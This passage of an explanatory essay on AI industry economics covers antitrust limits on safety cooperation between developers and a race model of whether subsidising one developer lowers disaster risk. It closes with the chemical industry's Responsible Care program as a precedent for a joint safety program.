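The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most who answered opposed a formal exemption for AI developers but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for much of the cooperation described so far. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and a warning about a flaw in a safeguard is fairly similar. An agreement about when to release a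 model, the kind of cooperation Amodei thinks the industry most needs, carries much more legal risk because it limits what customers can buy.

### Can it backfire to help the more careful developer?

A government or a cloud provider could help a careful developer win, for example with cheaper computing power, instead of making a careless one safer. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) used a mathematical model to find out when this help makes a disaster less likely, and found that it can also make one more likely.

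In the model, developers race to build a powerful AI. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (computing spent on performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (computing spent on safety)^*α* / performance^*θ*

Safety here means the odds against causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means nine to one, or a 90% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each task, while *α* and *β* set how quickly results improve with extra computing. The most important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder it becomes to make an AI safe as its capability grows. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and everyone suffers a loss if there is one.

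Suppose *α* and *β* are both one-half, and computing becomes cheap enough that a developer uses four times as much for each task, which doubles its performance. If *θ* is 0.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise from 9 to 1 to about 12.7 to 1, which raises the probability from 90% to 93%. If *θ* is 2, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing for all of them therefore makes a disaster less likely if *θ* is 0.5 and more likely if it is 2.

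When computing becomes cheaper for only one developer, that developer can afford more safety, but its competitor falls behind and may cut corners to catch up. If the discount is large enough, the competitor has little hope of winning, so the favored developer can spend heavily on safety without losing the race. In the model, the chance of a disaster then falls toward zero. Jensen and colleagues caution that this depends on the prize being fixed, since a developer that benefits from a better AI apart from winning the race would keep improving it even with no one close behind.

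It is harder to decide which developer should get a modest discount. Jensen and colleagues compared a developer that correctly judges how hard safety is to achieve with one that underestimates the difficulty, and tested which of them should get computing at half price. If the second developer is only slightly too optimistic, it can be better to give it the discount. If it is wildly optimistic, it is better to give the discount to the first, provided that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. That conclusion doesn't hold if every developer can cause one, presumably because an overoptimistic developer is still dangerous when it loses.

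The developer to help may be the careless one, odd as that sounds, because it cuts safety most under pressure. Jensen and colleagues explain this using a related case, in which the developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be. The less worried developer cuts safety sharply when pressed, so a discount that puts it ahead lets it spend more on safety. The more worried developer won't cut safety as much even when it falls behind.

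These results come from calculations at many chosen values, so they are patterns in the model, not proofs. The model also omits customers who leave after a small accident. Even so, it gives a reason to doubt that a safety-branded developer makes the industry safer just by growing. After the break-ins of 2026, it is hard to argue that Anthropic is vastly more careful than OpenAI, and those accidents happened during testing, before anyone had won. These conditions are closer to the situation in which helping the more careful developer may backfire.

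Jensen and colleagues did not study what happens when one developer gives another a safeguard. In their terms, the gift would raise the rival's *A*, so the same computing would produce more safety. The rival might keep all the extra safety or move some computing from safety to performance. A developer that wants to make the industry safer should therefore prefer to share safeguards that a rival can add without cutting back elsewhere, such as a warning about a specific flaw.

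### What the chemical industry's joint program achieved

Chemical companies have tried to protect themselves from each other's accidents by working together. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole industry. In 1988 the main US trade association for chemical makers started Responsible Care, a program of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt.

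Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, examined how accidents at US chemical companies affected the share prices of other chemical companies. The harm to the other companies grew after Bhopal and shrank after Responsible Care began. In the two-firm model, the program seems to have lowered *c*, the fraction of its customers that a company loses because of a rival's accident. Some of the improvement may instead have come from new laws on chemical hazards that Congress passed in the same period, or from the fading memory of Bhopal.

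Less spillover doesn't prove that the companies had become safer. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of Responsible Care were reducing their pollution more slowly than companies outside it. The program at that time had no outside inspections and no real punishment for members that ignored the codes, so a company could join for the reputation without polluting less. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that the program cut accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. Members may have worked harder on accidents because an explosion is more likely to make the news than gradual pollution.

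AI developers could get the same protection from a joint program, whether or not it made their models safer. If customers trusted every member of the Frontier Model Forum a little more, each would lose less from an accident at another. A careless member would gain the most, because it would share the group's reputation without doing the safety work. A developer that markets itself as safer would also lose part of what sets it apart, so it has a commercial reason to insist that the program inspect members and be able to expel those that fail.
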